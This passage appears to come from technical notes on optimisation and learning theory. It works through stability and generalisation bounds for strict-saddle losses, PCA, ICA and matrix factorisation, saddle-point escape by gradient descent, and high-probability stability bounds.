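When the definition holds for every training set, the comparison of minimisers from the previous section carries over with μ replaced by α. The losses of any two minima of F_S on any example then differ by at most 2G²/(αn), and the uniform stability of an exact minimiser is at most 4G²/(αn) for n above 2·max(G/τ, L/γ). If an algorithm stops at a point where the gradient norm is q < τ and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −γ, that point is within q/α of a minimum, which adds at most 2Gq/α to the stability bound. Under the PL inequality, a small gradient alone would guarantee that the point is near a minimum, but here the algorithm could have stopped at a saddle.

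### A loss with one parameter

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the constants. Let

f(w; z) = ¼(w² − z)²,

where z lies between 0.5 and 1.5 with mean 1, and |w| ≤ 1.5. The model tries to match w² to z, so w and −w are equally good. If the training examples have mean z̄, the empirical risk is ¼(w² − z̄)² plus a constant. It has minima at √z̄ and −√z̄ and a hilltop at 0. For a training set with z̄ = 1, the slope of the empirical risk is w³ − w and its curvature is 3w² − 1.

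| w | size of the slope | curvature | type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | downward-curving |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | −0.52 | downward-curving |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.08 | steep |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.92 | steep |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 1.43 | in a basin |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.00 | in a basin |
| 1.2 | 0.53 | 3.32 | steep |

The PL inequality fails at w = 0 for every μ, because the slope is zero there and the risk is ¼ above its minimum. For the strict-saddle property, take α = γ = ½. The curvature is at least ½ for w ≥ 0.707, which is 0.293 away from the minimum at 1. The definition limits the basin to half that distance on either side of the minimum, so it runs from about 0.854 to 1.146. The curvature is at most −½ for |w| ≤ 0.408. In the remaining regions the slope is smallest in magnitude at the inner edge of the basin, which gives τ = 0.23.

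Over the whole range of w and z, the slope of a single-example loss is at most 2.625, at w = 1.5 and z = 0.5, and its curvature is at most 6.25. With G = 2.625 and L = 6.25, G/τ is 11.3 and L/γ is 12.5, so the theorem starts at n = 13. The bound is

2G²/(αn) ≈ 28/n.

The bound is 2.1 at n = 13 and 0.0028 at n = 10,000. Since the loss never exceeds 0.77, the bound is informative only for n above 36.

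These constants assume z̄ = 1. For other values, α and γ scale with z̄, and τ scales with z̄^(3/2). The least favourable case is z̄ = 0.5, where α = γ = ¼ and τ = 0.082. With these values, which cover every possible training set, the theorem applies from n = 33 and gives a bound of 55/n.

The equal-depth condition holds exactly in this example because the loss on each data point depends on w only through w². Each loss therefore takes the same value at √z̄ and −√z̄, so it does not matter which minimum the algorithm returns.

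One can also compute the true stability. The leave-one-out minimiser satisfies v² = (nz̄ − zᵢ)/(n − 1), and working out the losses gives an average difference of

σ²(2n − 1)/(4n(n − 1)) ≈ σ²/(2n),

where σ² is the variance of z. Since z lies within ½ of its mean, σ² is at most ¼, and the stability is at most about 1/(8n). The theorem's bound is more than 200 times larger. Almost all of the difference comes from using constants for the whole interval. Close to the minima the slope of a single-example loss is at most about ½ and the curvature of the average is about 2. With G = ½ and α = 2, the sum G²/(2αn) + G²/(2α(n − 1)) from the corrected proof is about 1/(8n), which matches the exact value.

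Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz state the theorem for parameters in the whole space, where this loss has no finite G. The restriction to |w| ≤ 1.5 is harmless here because the minimisers are always within 1.23 of zero, so the gradient vanishes at them, which is all the proof requires. One could also change each loss beyond |w| = 1.5 so that it grows linearly. G would then be finite on the whole line, and the slope of the empirical risk would stay above τ.

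### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which data vary most. In the simplest version, the data are vectors z of length at most 1, and the task is to find a unit vector w that minimises the average reconstruction error

F(w) = ½E‖z − ⟨w, z⟩w‖².

This equals −½wᵀCw up to a constant, where C = E[zzᵀ], so the best w is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. The empirical risk replaces C with A, the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the training set. The empirical risk has exactly two minima, u₁ and −u₁, where u₁ is the leading eigenvector of A. Each example has the same loss at both, so the equal-depth condition again holds exactly.

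The parameters are now confined to the unit sphere, where only a constant function can satisfy the PL inequality. The objective has a maximum on the sphere, and its gradient along the sphere is zero there. PL requires every point with zero gradient to be a global minimum, so the maximum and minimum values must be equal. The strict-saddle property allows such maxima, but its definition has to account for the constraint.

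Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz extend it to any surface that smooth equations define, provided the gradients of these equations are linearly independent. Only the part of the gradient that points along the surface counts, and the curvature is the curvature along the surface. A point is in a basin if there is a local minimum w* with

‖∇F_S(w)‖²/(2α) ≥ F_S(w) − F_S(w*) ≥ (α/2)‖w − w*‖².

These are the PL inequality and quadratic growth, both relative to a nearby minimum. The rest of the proof and the bound 2G²/(αn) are unchanged.

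For PCA the constants depend on the eigengap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues. Let g and ĝ be the eigengaps of C and A. On the circle through u₁ and the second eigenvector u₂, the empirical risk at angle θ from u₁ is ½ĝ sin²θ above its minimum. Its slope is ½ĝ sin 2θ and its curvature is ĝ cos 2θ. The curvature is at least ½ĝ within 30° of u₁ and at most −½ĝ within 30° of u₂, and the slope is at least ¼ĝ between 15° and 75°. On this circle the risk is therefore strict saddle with α = γ = ½ĝ and τ = ¼ĝ.

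The proof for the whole sphere writes w in the eigenvectors of A, with coordinates aᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. The squares aᵢ² add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities for the eigenvalues. Their mean is λ = wᵀAw, and the slope of the risk is exactly their standard deviation:

‖∇F_S(w)‖² = Σᵢ aᵢ²(λ − λᵢ)².

Suppose that the slope is at most τ, for some τ below ĝ/32. At most 1/256 of the probability can then belong to eigenvalues more than 16τ from λ. There are two cases:

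- If λ₁ is within 16τ of λ, then a₁² is at least ½, because every other eigenvalue is at least ĝ below λ₁ and would pull the mean down. The point w is then close enough to u₁ or −u₁ to be in a basin.
- If λ₁ is further away, then a₁² is at most 1/256, and the curvature along the sphere towards u₁ is (λ − λ₁)(1 − 2a₁²)/(1 − a₁²), which is below −15τ.

All three constants are therefore of order ĝ. Sun and colleagues also give the eigenvector problem as an example, with parameters proportional to an eigengap.

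Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that the stability and the expected generalisation gap of PCA are at most

4/(n·g),

once n is at least of order log(d/δ)/g², where d is the dimension of the data and δ is the probability that the gap of A is too small.

The bound with constant 4 is correct, but it does not follow from their calculation. They use G = 1 and, after converting ĝ to g, obtain α = g/4 for quadratic growth, so 2G²/(αn) is 8/(ng). However, the loss −½⟨w, z⟩² has slope at most ½ along the sphere when z has length at most 1, so G is ½ and the bound improves to 2/(ng).

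The saddles turn out not to matter for PCA. With a the absolute value of the first coordinate of w and D its distance to the nearer of u₁ and −u₁,

F_S(w) − min F_S ≥ ½ĝ(1 − a²) ≥ ½ĝ(1 − a) = ¼ĝD².

Quadratic growth thus holds on the entire sphere with constant ĝ/2, and this is enough for the stability argument without first showing that v lies in a basin. The steep and downward-curving regions help an algorithm find the minimum.

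### How many examples PCA needs

The bound 4/(ng) contains the gap g of C, but the proof uses the gap of A, so the training set has to be large enough for A to have a comparable gap. Each eigenvalue of A differs from the corresponding eigenvalue of C by at most the spectral norm ‖A − C‖, the largest absolute eigenvalue of A − C. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz require ‖A − C‖ ≤ g/2, but λ₁ could then fall by g/2 while λ₂ rises by g/2, which would close the gap. Requiring ‖A − C‖ ≤ g/4 instead leaves a gap of at least g/2 and changes only the constants.

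The matrix Bernstein inequality, which bounds the spectral norm of a sum of independent random matrices with mean zero, shows how many examples this takes. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (Tropp, 2015) applies it to sample covariance matrices such as A. For vectors of length at most 1, the error ‖A − C‖ is typically no larger than about √(2 log(d)/n). The logarithm arises because the bound has to hold in all d directions at once. Reducing this error to g/4 takes of order log(d)/g² examples. For g = 0.1, d = 1,000 and a failure probability of 1%, the inequality gives about 40,000. The conditions G/τ and L/γ of the strict-saddle theorem require only of order 1/g examples, about 640 with the constants above, so the gap requirement determines how many examples the theorem needs. On the rare training sets where the gap of A is too small, the loss is still at most ½, so they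 add at most δ/2 to the average risk.

To reach an excess risk of ε, PCA then needs about

1/g² + 1/(εg)

examples, up to logarithms. Without any assumption on the gap, the number is of order 1/ε². The table compares the two formulas for g = 0.1, without constants or logarithms.

| Target excess risk ε | With the gap, 1/g² + 1/(εg) | Without a gap, 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
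| 0.001 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,100 | 100,000,000 |

The gap helps only when the target ε is well below g. The matrix Bernstein inequality can bound the excess risk by itself, since the two risks are nearly equal everywhere when ‖A − C‖ is small, but this requires ‖A − C‖ to be of order ε and therefore 1/ε² examples. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz use the inequality only to an accuracy of order g, then use the stability argument to bound the excess risk by ε.

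The slow rate is the best possible without a gap. Gonen, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2014) prove in *Subspace Learning with Partial Information* that finding the best k-dimensional subspace to accuracy ε takes at least of order k/ε² examples in the worst case, for k ≤ d/2 and ε < 1/128. In their hard case for k = 1, the data lie along two perpendicular directions, and a biased coin chooses the direction of each example. The coin lands on its favoured side with probability (1 + 16ε)/2, so picking the wrong direction increases the expected error by 16ε. Finding out which direction the coin favours takes of order 1/ε² tosses.

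The eigengap in this example is 16ε, so it shrinks with the target accuracy. This is consistent with the fast rate, because 1/g² + 1/(εg) is also of order 1/ε² when g = 16ε. The same construction with a fixed bias g shows that no algorithm can reliably tell the best direction from the second-best until there are of order 1/g² examples. The factor log d, by contrast, comes from the proof technique.

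For large n, one can check the fast rate against an exact result. El Hanchi, Erdogdu and Maddison (2025), in *A Geometric Analysis of PCA*, derive the limiting distribution of n times the excess risk. In the case of a single direction, its mean is

½ Σᵢ≥₂ E[⟨uᵢ, z⟩²⟨u₁, z⟩²]/(λ₁ − λᵢ),

where uᵢ and λᵢ now belong to C. If z has length at most 1, the numerators add up to at most ¼, so the mean is at most 1/(8g). The excess risk is then at most about 1/(8ng), which is 32 times smaller than 4/(ng) but has the same dependence on n and g. Data in the plane with coordinates ±√((1 + g)/2) and ±√((1 − g)/2) and independent random signs have an eigengap of g and a limiting mean of (1 − g²)/(8g). The rate 1/(ng) is therefore right in the worst case.

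The sum can be much smaller than 1/(8g) for other data, because only directions with eigenvalues close to λ₁ have small denominators. El Hanchi and colleagues' result also covers subspaces of any dimension k, where the relevant gap is between the kth eigenvalue and the next. They also prove a finite-sample bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ and equals 75/(nδ) times the corresponding sum without the factor ½. This bound too applies only once the number of examples passes a threshold that grows like the inverse square of the gap. They attribute the largest part of this requirement to the step that brings the estimated subspace within 45° of the true one, and they think that step is probably loose.

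## Limits of the strict-saddle theorem: dimension, symmetry and the path of gradient descent

The bound 2G²/(αn) from the previous section holds for an exact minimiser of a strict-saddle empirical risk whose minima are isolated and equally deep. One can often verify the strict-saddle property only for the population risk. Many problems also have whole curves or surfaces of minima. Gradient descent stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one.

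### When only the population risk is strict saddle

For PCA, the empirical risk has a simple formula, so one can check it directly. In most problems the population risk F is easier to analyse, since averaging over the data distribution removes the noise. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz therefore prove a second theorem, which assumes that F is (α, γ, τ)-strict saddle and that w lies in a ball of radius B.

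The proof shows that, with high probability, no point with population risk more than ε above the minimum can be a local minimum of F_S. At a steep point w, where ‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ τ, the empirical gradient is an average of n independent vectors of length at most G, so it lies within about G/√n of ∇F(w). For large n, its length is therefore at least τ/2. The empirical gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, so its length is at least τ/4 everywhere within τ/(4L) of w.

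About (16BL/τ)^d balls of this radius cover the domain, where d is the number of parameters. The argument has to hold at every centre at once, and the probability that it fails at any one centre falls exponentially with n. So n has to grow with the logarithm of the number of balls, which is proportional to d.

The same covering argument works for Hessians at downward-curving points. In a basin, a point more than ε above the minimum has a gradient of length at least √(2αε), by strong convexity, so the argument for steep points applies with √(2αε) in place of τ. Up to logarithms, the published number of examples is

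d (G/τ² + L/γ² + L/(αε)).

The powers in this formula cannot be right. Multiplying every loss by 10 multiplies G, L, α, γ, τ and ε by 10 and leaves the problem unchanged, but the formula gives a tenth as many examples. To estimate a gradient to accuracy τ takes of order G²/τ² examples, and the corrected count is

d (G²/τ² + L²/γ² + G²/(αε)).

This still falls like 1/ε, but it is about d/2 times the 2G²/(αε) examples of the first theorem when ε is small.

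In return, the minima of the empirical risk no longer have to be equally deep. In the earlier two-valley problem with random tilts, the generalisation gap is about 0.8/√n, but the minimiser of F_S lies only an eighth of the average tilt from the bottom of F's valley, so the excess risk is only 1/(16n) on average. The model is good, but its empirical risk is too low, which makes the gap large.

The theorem also covers algorithms that stop at any local minimum of F_S. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz remark that if the minima of F have different values, the same number of examples brings the population risk at every local minimum of F_S within ε of the risk at some local minimum of F.

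The factor d in the last term is avoidable at the price of a factor L/α. The following argument is not in the paper. Suppose n is large enough that F_S is α/2-strongly convex in each basin of F and has its minima there, and let w⋆ be the minimum of F in the basin that contains ŵ. Strong convexity gives (α/2)‖ŵ − w⋆‖ ≤ ‖∇F_S(w⋆)‖. For a fixed w⋆, the right-hand side has a mean square of at most G²/n, so by smoothness the excess risk is at most about

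2LG²/(α²n).

If F has K minima, ŵ may lie in any of their basins, which adds a factor of order log K. The dimension then affects only how many examples are needed for the bound to apply.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as several voices recorded together by several microphones. In the version that Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz study, x consists of d independent random signs, and the task is to find the columns a₁, …, a_d of an unknown matrix A from observations of y = Ax. These columns are perpendicular unit vectors.

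For a unit vector u, the fourth power of ⟨y, u⟩ has mean 3 − 2Σᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴. The loss ½(⟨y, u⟩⁴ − 3) therefore has the population risk

F(u) = −Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴,

whose only local minima on the sphere are the 2d points aᵢ and −aᵢ. Ge and colleagues proved in 2015 that F is strict saddle, with α constant, γ = 7/d and τ an inverse power of d. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that one column takes poly(d) + d^(3/2)/ε examples, up to logarithms, and all the columns take poly(d) + d^(5/2)/ε, where poly(d) is an unspecified power of d.

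These rates carry over the wrong powers from the general formula. The gradient on one example is 2⟨y, u⟩³y, whose mean square length can be of order d, so the corrected theorem gives d²/ε for one column. For small ε, the number of examples actually needed is lower than both the published and the corrected rates. At a₁, the slope of a single loss in the direction aⱼ is 2x₁xⱼ, which has variance 4, and the curvature of F is 4. The empirical minimiser's error therefore has variance 1/(4n) in each of d − 1 directions, and its excess risk is (d − 1)/(2n). For d = 10 and ε = 0.01 this gives 450 examples, whereas the published rate gives about 3,200 and the corrected one 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

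The poly(d) term is a much bigger problem. The proof uses τ = 4(10d)⁻⁸, which is 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for d = 10, so 1/τ² alone is about 6 × 10³⁰. The d^(5/2)/ε term would matter only if ε were far smaller than any useful target accuracy.

### Transferring the whole landscape

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, use a similar covering argument to compare the two risks at every point. If the noise in the gradients has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the Hessians satisfy similar conditions, then throughout a ball

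‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ σ√(Cd log(n)/n),

and the Hessians differ by at most σ times this amount. The constant C depends on the radius of the ball and the probability of failure, among other things.

Their main consequence requires F to be strongly Morse, meaning that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least γ in absolute value wherever the gradient norm is at most τ. Once n exceeds a multiple of d log(n)·max(σ²/τ², σ⁴/γ²), the stationary points of F_S and F match one to one. Matched points have the same number of downward directions, so minima correspond to minima and saddles to saddles. The ratio σ²/τ² has the same form as the corrected term G²/τ² above.

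One application is to the squared difference between a label and a logistic function of ⟨w, x⟩, the loss in Lei and Ying's experiment on IJCNN. If the labels follow such a model, the empirical risk has a single local minimum once n is a large enough multiple of d log d, and gradient descent converges to it at a linear rate. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians, the empirical risk has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the two centres. If only s of the d parameters are non-zero, adding an ℓ1 penalty reduces the required n from order d to order s, up to logarithms.

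The strong Morse condition rules out some simple problems. Li, Tang and Wakin (2019), in *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk*, give the example ¼‖xxᵀ − x⋆x⋆ᵀ‖²_F, which arises in recovering a vector x⋆ from random measurements of x⋆x⋆ᵀ. At x = 0 its Hessian is −x⋆x⋆ᵀ, which has one negative eigenvalue and the rest zero. Their theorem requires only that the smallest eigenvalue be at least γ in absolute value wherever the gradient is small. The local minima of the empirical and population risks then correspond, and any saddle of F_S in these regions is strict.

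A matching landscape is not enough for the stability theorem of the previous section, because F_S can still take different values at its minima. In ICA these values differ by order √d/n, and the factor n in the leave-one-out identity turns this difference into a term of order √d, which does not shrink as n grows.

For PCA, the number of examples needed for the transfer grows only with log d, rather than in proportion to d, because a single matrix determines the risk at every w and the data lie in a ball of radius 1.

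### Symmetry and minima that are not isolated

A continuous symmetry causes a failure that more data cannot repair. Take the loss ¼(w² − z)² from the previous section and give the model two parameters:

f(w; z) = ¼(w₁² + w₂² − z)².

Rotating w leaves every loss unchanged. If the training examples have mean 1, the empirical risk is ¼(r² − 1)² plus a constant, where r is the length of w, and its minima form the circle r = 1. At each minimum the curvature is 2 in the radial direction and 0 along the circle, so the risk is not strongly convex near any minimum. It is therefore not strict saddle for any α > 0.

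Low-rank matrix factorisation has the same symmetry. It approximates a matrix M by UUᵀ, where U has d rows and k columns, by minimising ½‖UUᵀ − M‖²_F. For any k × k orthogonal matrix Q, UQ gives the same product as U, so the minima form a surface when k > 1. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz list matrix completion, the version with missing entries, among the strict-saddle problems, but for k > 1 this symmetry rules out the strong convexity that their first definition requires.

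The PL inequality holds near the minima. In the circle example,

½‖∇F_S(w)‖² = 2r²(F_S(w) − min F_S),

so μ = 2r² at distance r from the origin. At the origin itself the inequality fails, because the gradient is zero at the top of a hill. Charles and Papailiopoulos say that their stability results need no saddle-point conditions, but their global PL assumption rules out this hilltop, as the strict-saddle definition rules out the circle.

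The definition that Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz use on curved surfaces such as the sphere allows both, because in a basin it requires only the PL inequality and quadratic growth relative to a nearby minimum. They introduce it because it is often easier to verify, but it also allows minima that are not isolated. For r ≤ 0.707, the curvature at right angles to w is r² − 1, which is at most −½. For larger r, both inequalities hold with α = 1. Every point therefore either has a direction of downward curvature or lies in a basin, and the unchanged proof gives the stability 2G²/(αn). Each loss depends on w only through its length, so the minima are equally deep on every training set, and two models on opposite sides of the circle can have the same loss on every example.

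For matrix factorisation, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, prove the corresponding facts. Suppose M has rank k, largest singular value σ₁ and smallest non-zero singular value σₖ. Every U then has a gradient of at least σₖ^(3/2)/24, or a curvature of at most −σₖ/3, or lies within √σₖ/3 of the set of minima. Near that set a regularity condition holds:

⟨∇F(U), U − U⋆⟩ ≥ (σₖ/3)‖U − U⋆‖² + ‖∇F(U)‖²/(20σ₁),

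where U⋆ is the nearest minimum. Without its last term this is the restricted secant inequality, which for smooth functions implies the PL inequality and quadratic growth with smaller constants. A strict-saddle stability bound therefore holds for an empirical risk with this landscape, if its minima are equally deep on neighbouring training sets.

Li and colleagues instead remove the symmetry by treating all the matrices UQ as a single point of a new space. In that space the minima are isolated, and the Hessian at each minimum has no zero eigenvalue. This requires U to have full rank, since otherwise the sets of equivalent matrices have different dimensions.

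### Stopping near a minimum

Recall that a point w with gradient norm q < τ and no Hessian eigenvalue at or below −γ is within q/α of a minimum. To see why, let w̄ be the minimum of the basin that contains w. Because F_S is α-strongly convex around w̄ and ∇F_S(w̄) = 0,

α‖w − w̄‖² ≤ ⟨∇F_S(w), w − w̄⟩ ≤ q‖w − w̄‖.

Dividing by α‖w − w̄‖ gives ‖w − w̄‖ ≤ q/α. The losses of w and w̄ on any example then differ by at most Gq/α, and stopping early adds the same amount to the excess-risk bound. Stopping at q = G/n raises the bound from 2G²/(αn) to 3G²/(αn).

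The curvature condition is essential. On the one-parameter risk ¼(w² − 1)², the slope at w = 0.001 is only about 0.001 in magnitude, but the risk is almost ¼ above its minimum. One can test the curvature with a few Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

### Whether gradient descent reaches a minimum

Near a saddle of a quadratic function, gradient descent moves away from the saddle along the downward directions and towards it along the others, so it converges to the saddle only if it starts with no displacement along the downward directions.

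*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) extends this to general functions. By the stable manifold theorem, the points near a strict saddle from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which has volume zero. For η < 1/L the gradient step is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the set of starting points from which gradient descent ever reaches this surface also has volume zero. Gradient descent from a random start therefore converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero.

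Later work relaxed the assumptions:

- *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that are not isolated, which matters for problems with a continuous symmetry.
- *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers coordinate descent, mirror descent and gradient descent on curved surfaces.
- Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, cover step sizes that change over time and may tend to zero, without assuming isolated saddles or a finite L. They report that an earlier proof for shrinking steps works only for isolated saddles, which its authors confirmed.
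- Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*, cover SGD, including the common practice of reshuffling the data before each pass.

Earlier results for SGD assumed noise in every direction. This assumption fails when there are no more examples than parameters, because the gradient noise from n examples spans at most n − 1 dimensions. It also fails under interpolation, where the noise vanishes at the solutions.

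None of these theorems bounds the number of steps. A run that starts at distance a from the saddle along a direction of curvature −γ needs about log(1/a)/(ηγ) steps to leave, which is a small number unless a is extremely small. But escape can take much longer when there are several saddles. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) build a smooth function on which gradient descent passes d saddles in a row. As the run leaves one saddle, it moves closer to the ridge of the next. With their constants, each saddle takes at least 3.7 times as many steps as the one before. For d = 10 the run needs more than 130,000 steps, and for d = 20 about 70 billion.

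This slow escape happens with probability one when the start is uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d. However, the minima lie outside the cube, and Du and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can be as slow when they lie inside it. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) constructs a slow case with only two parameters.

Occasional noise removes the problem. In the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, gradient descent moves w to a random point in a small ball around it whenever the gradient is small and the last such move was long enough ago. If the risk has not fallen by a set amount after a fixed number of steps, the algorithm returns the point from before the move, so it tests the curvature using only gradients and function values. If H bounds how fast the Hessian changes, the algorithm finds a point with gradient at most ε and no curvature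 below −√(Hε) in

(LΔ/ε²)·log⁴(dLΔ/(ε²δ))

steps, up to a constant, where Δ bounds how far the starting risk is above its minimum and δ is the probability of failure. Without the logarithm, this is the usual count for reaching a small gradient. Ge and colleagues, who add noise at every step, need a number of steps that grows at least like d⁴.

For a strict-saddle risk, setting ε to the smaller of τ and γ²/H makes the algorithm end near a minimum. Ordinary gradient descent then reduces the gradient to G/n in about κ log n further steps, where κ is now the condition number inside the basin.

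The constants are pessimistic. On ¼(w² − 1)² with |w| ≤ 1.5, L is 5.75, H is 9, and the target ε is 0.028. The fourth power of the logarithmic factor in their algorithm is at least 12⁴, so the guarantee is at least about 39 million steps, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 gets from w = 0.001 into the basin in about 80 steps.

The matrix factorisation objective is a polynomial of degree four, so its gradient has no finite global Lipschitz constant L. Jin and colleagues show that the iterates stay bounded, and *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) studies escape from saddle points more generally, under weaker smoothness conditions.

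### How a difference of 1/n grows near a saddle

The factor 1 + ηγ that carries a run away from a saddle also drives two runs apart. Suppose gradient descent runs on S and on S′ from the same point near a saddle, and consider the worst case, in which the example that differs pushes the runs in opposite directions along the downward direction. Their gradients at the same point then differ by 2G/n, and the distance between them satisfies

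δₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηγ)δₜ + 2ηG/n, so δₜ = (2G/(γn))((1 + ηγ)^t − 1).

The distance reaches 1 after about log(n)/(ηγ) steps. For G = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, this takes 255 steps with a million examples and 396 with a billion. If the step size is c/t instead, the distance grows by a factor of about t^(cγ) after t steps, so it reaches constant size after on the order of n^(1/(cγ)) steps, though escape from the saddle slows down in the same way.

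PCA in the plane shows how little this can matter for the final losses. Let each example be z = (±a, ±b) with independent random signs, a² + b² = 1 and an eigengap of a² − b² = 0.1. The sample has an odd number of examples, about a million, and those whose two signs have a positive product outnumber the rest by one. Replacing one of them with an example whose product is negative reverses the majority. Gradient descent runs with η = 1 from (0, 1), which maximises the loss when the data are evenly balanced. The last column of the table is for the test example (a, b), whose loss always lies between 0 and ½.

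| Step | Distance between the two runs | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.0005 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 0.000005 |

The runs end at almost opposite points of the circle, the greatest distance possible, so the bound Gδ_T is useless. But the loss is the same at w and −w, and the final losses on every example agree to within about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Gradient descent stopped around step 128 is unstable, with a uniform stability constant of about ½, the largest possible loss. For larger n the same thing happens a little later.

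The generalisation gap, averaged over training sets, stays small at every step. Let m be the average product of the signs in the training set. The gap is at most |m|/4 at any step, and |m| is about 0.8/√n on average, so the expected gap never exceeds about 0.2/√n, or 0.0002 here. In most training sets, replacing one example cannot reverse the sign of m.

As in the earlier example with two valleys, a random starting point makes it unlikely that runs on a given pair of training sets separate, because they do so only if they start between the two hilltops. For PCA in the plane, the chance of that is about 3 in a million. Passing several saddles can make separation much more likely. In the construction of Du and colleagues, suppose a run starts at distances x₁ and x₂ from the ridges of the first two saddles. By the time it leaves the first saddle, its distance from the second ridge has shrunk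 from x₂ to roughly x₂·x₁^2.7. Replacing one of n training examples can shift a run by about 1/n. With a million examples and a uniform start, the probability that a run is within 1/n of the ridge is about 1% at the second saddle and above two thirds at the fourth.

Perturbations help here too. Jin and colleagues prove that perturbed gradient descent rarely gets stuck at a saddle. They use the same growth of differences to show that if two points in the perturbation ball differ enough along the downward direction, at least one must escape, so the points that stay stuck form only a thin band. If both runs receive the same random displacement from a ball of radius ρ, they leave on opposite sides only when the displacement puts them between two ridges at most 2G/(γn) apart. This has probability at most about G√d/(γnρ) per saddle, however close to the ridge the runs were when they arrived. For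 G = 1, γ = 0.5, d = 1,000, ρ = 0.01 and a million examples, the bound is about 0.6%.

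## High-probability bounds and rates faster than 1/n

Uniform stability bounds the generalisation gap only on average over training sets. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in that average, so the gap for the one training set used to train a model can be larger than the bound.

The excess risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality turns a bound of a on its average into a bound of a/δ that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor 1/δ makes this bound much weaker when it must hold for many models at once. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) gives the example of tuning, where people train with several settings and keep the best result. To cover 100 models, one has to replace δ by δ/100, which multiplies Markov's bound by 100. For δ = 0.01, a bound proportional to log(1/δ) would only double,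 because the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 9.2.

### Reducing ε√n to ε

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M and the algorithm has uniform stability ε. Replacing one training example changes the population risk of the trained model by at most ε and its empirical risk by at most ε + M/n. The gap is therefore a function of n independent examples, each of which can move it by at most 2ε + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far such a function strays from its mean, to about √n times the largest effect of one example. This is how Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

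|F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))| ≲ ε√(n log(1/δ)) + M√(log(1/δ)/n),

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The second term is the sampling error, which is present even if the algorithm ignores its data. The first is √n times larger than the bound on the average gap. For convex losses with a quadratic penalty, the best trade-off has ε of order 1/√n, and the first term then does not shrink at all as n grows.

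Feldman and Vondrák reduced the first term to √(Mε log(1/δ)) in 2018, and to ε log(n) log(n/δ), for M = 1, in 2019. As Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen recount, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy replaced log(n/δ) by log(1/δ) in 2020 and asked whether the remaining log n was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved in November 2026 that it is not:

|F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))| ≤ 84ε log(e²/δ) + 2√(V log(e²/δ)/n) + 4M log(e²/δ)/n,

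where V is the variance of the trained model's loss on a new example. The table gives the stability term of each bound, without constants, for M = 1, ε = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a million examples. The sampling error is then about 0.002.

| Result | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | ε√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(Mε log(1/δ)) | 0.068 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε log(n) log(n/δ) | 0.25 |
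| Bousquet and colleagues, 2020 | ε log(n) log(1/δ) | 0.064 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε log(1/δ) | 0.005 |

The 2019 bound is worse than the 2018 one here because its two logarithms multiply to about 250. The constants also matter, since the last bound is 0.55 when the factor of 84 is included.

The 2019 proof by Feldman and Vondrák starts by bounding the generalisation gap using a smaller dataset. With n′ examples the old bound is about ε√n′ + 1/√n′, and setting n′ = 1/ε gives 2√ε, which is the 2018 rate. They then subtract the mean of the loss and cut off values outside a narrower range, without making the algorithm less stable. Repeating both steps about log n times produces the logarithm in the bound.

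Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen avoid the repetition. Let f̄(z) be the loss on z averaged over all training sets. This function does not depend on S, so the difference between its population mean and its average over S is ordinary sampling error. The rest of the generalisation gap is, up to 2ε, an average (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(S). Each hᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ when the other examples are fixed, and over the other examples when zᵢ is fixed, so it contains only interactions between zᵢ and the other examples. Replacing any one of those other examples changes hᵢ by at most 2ε.

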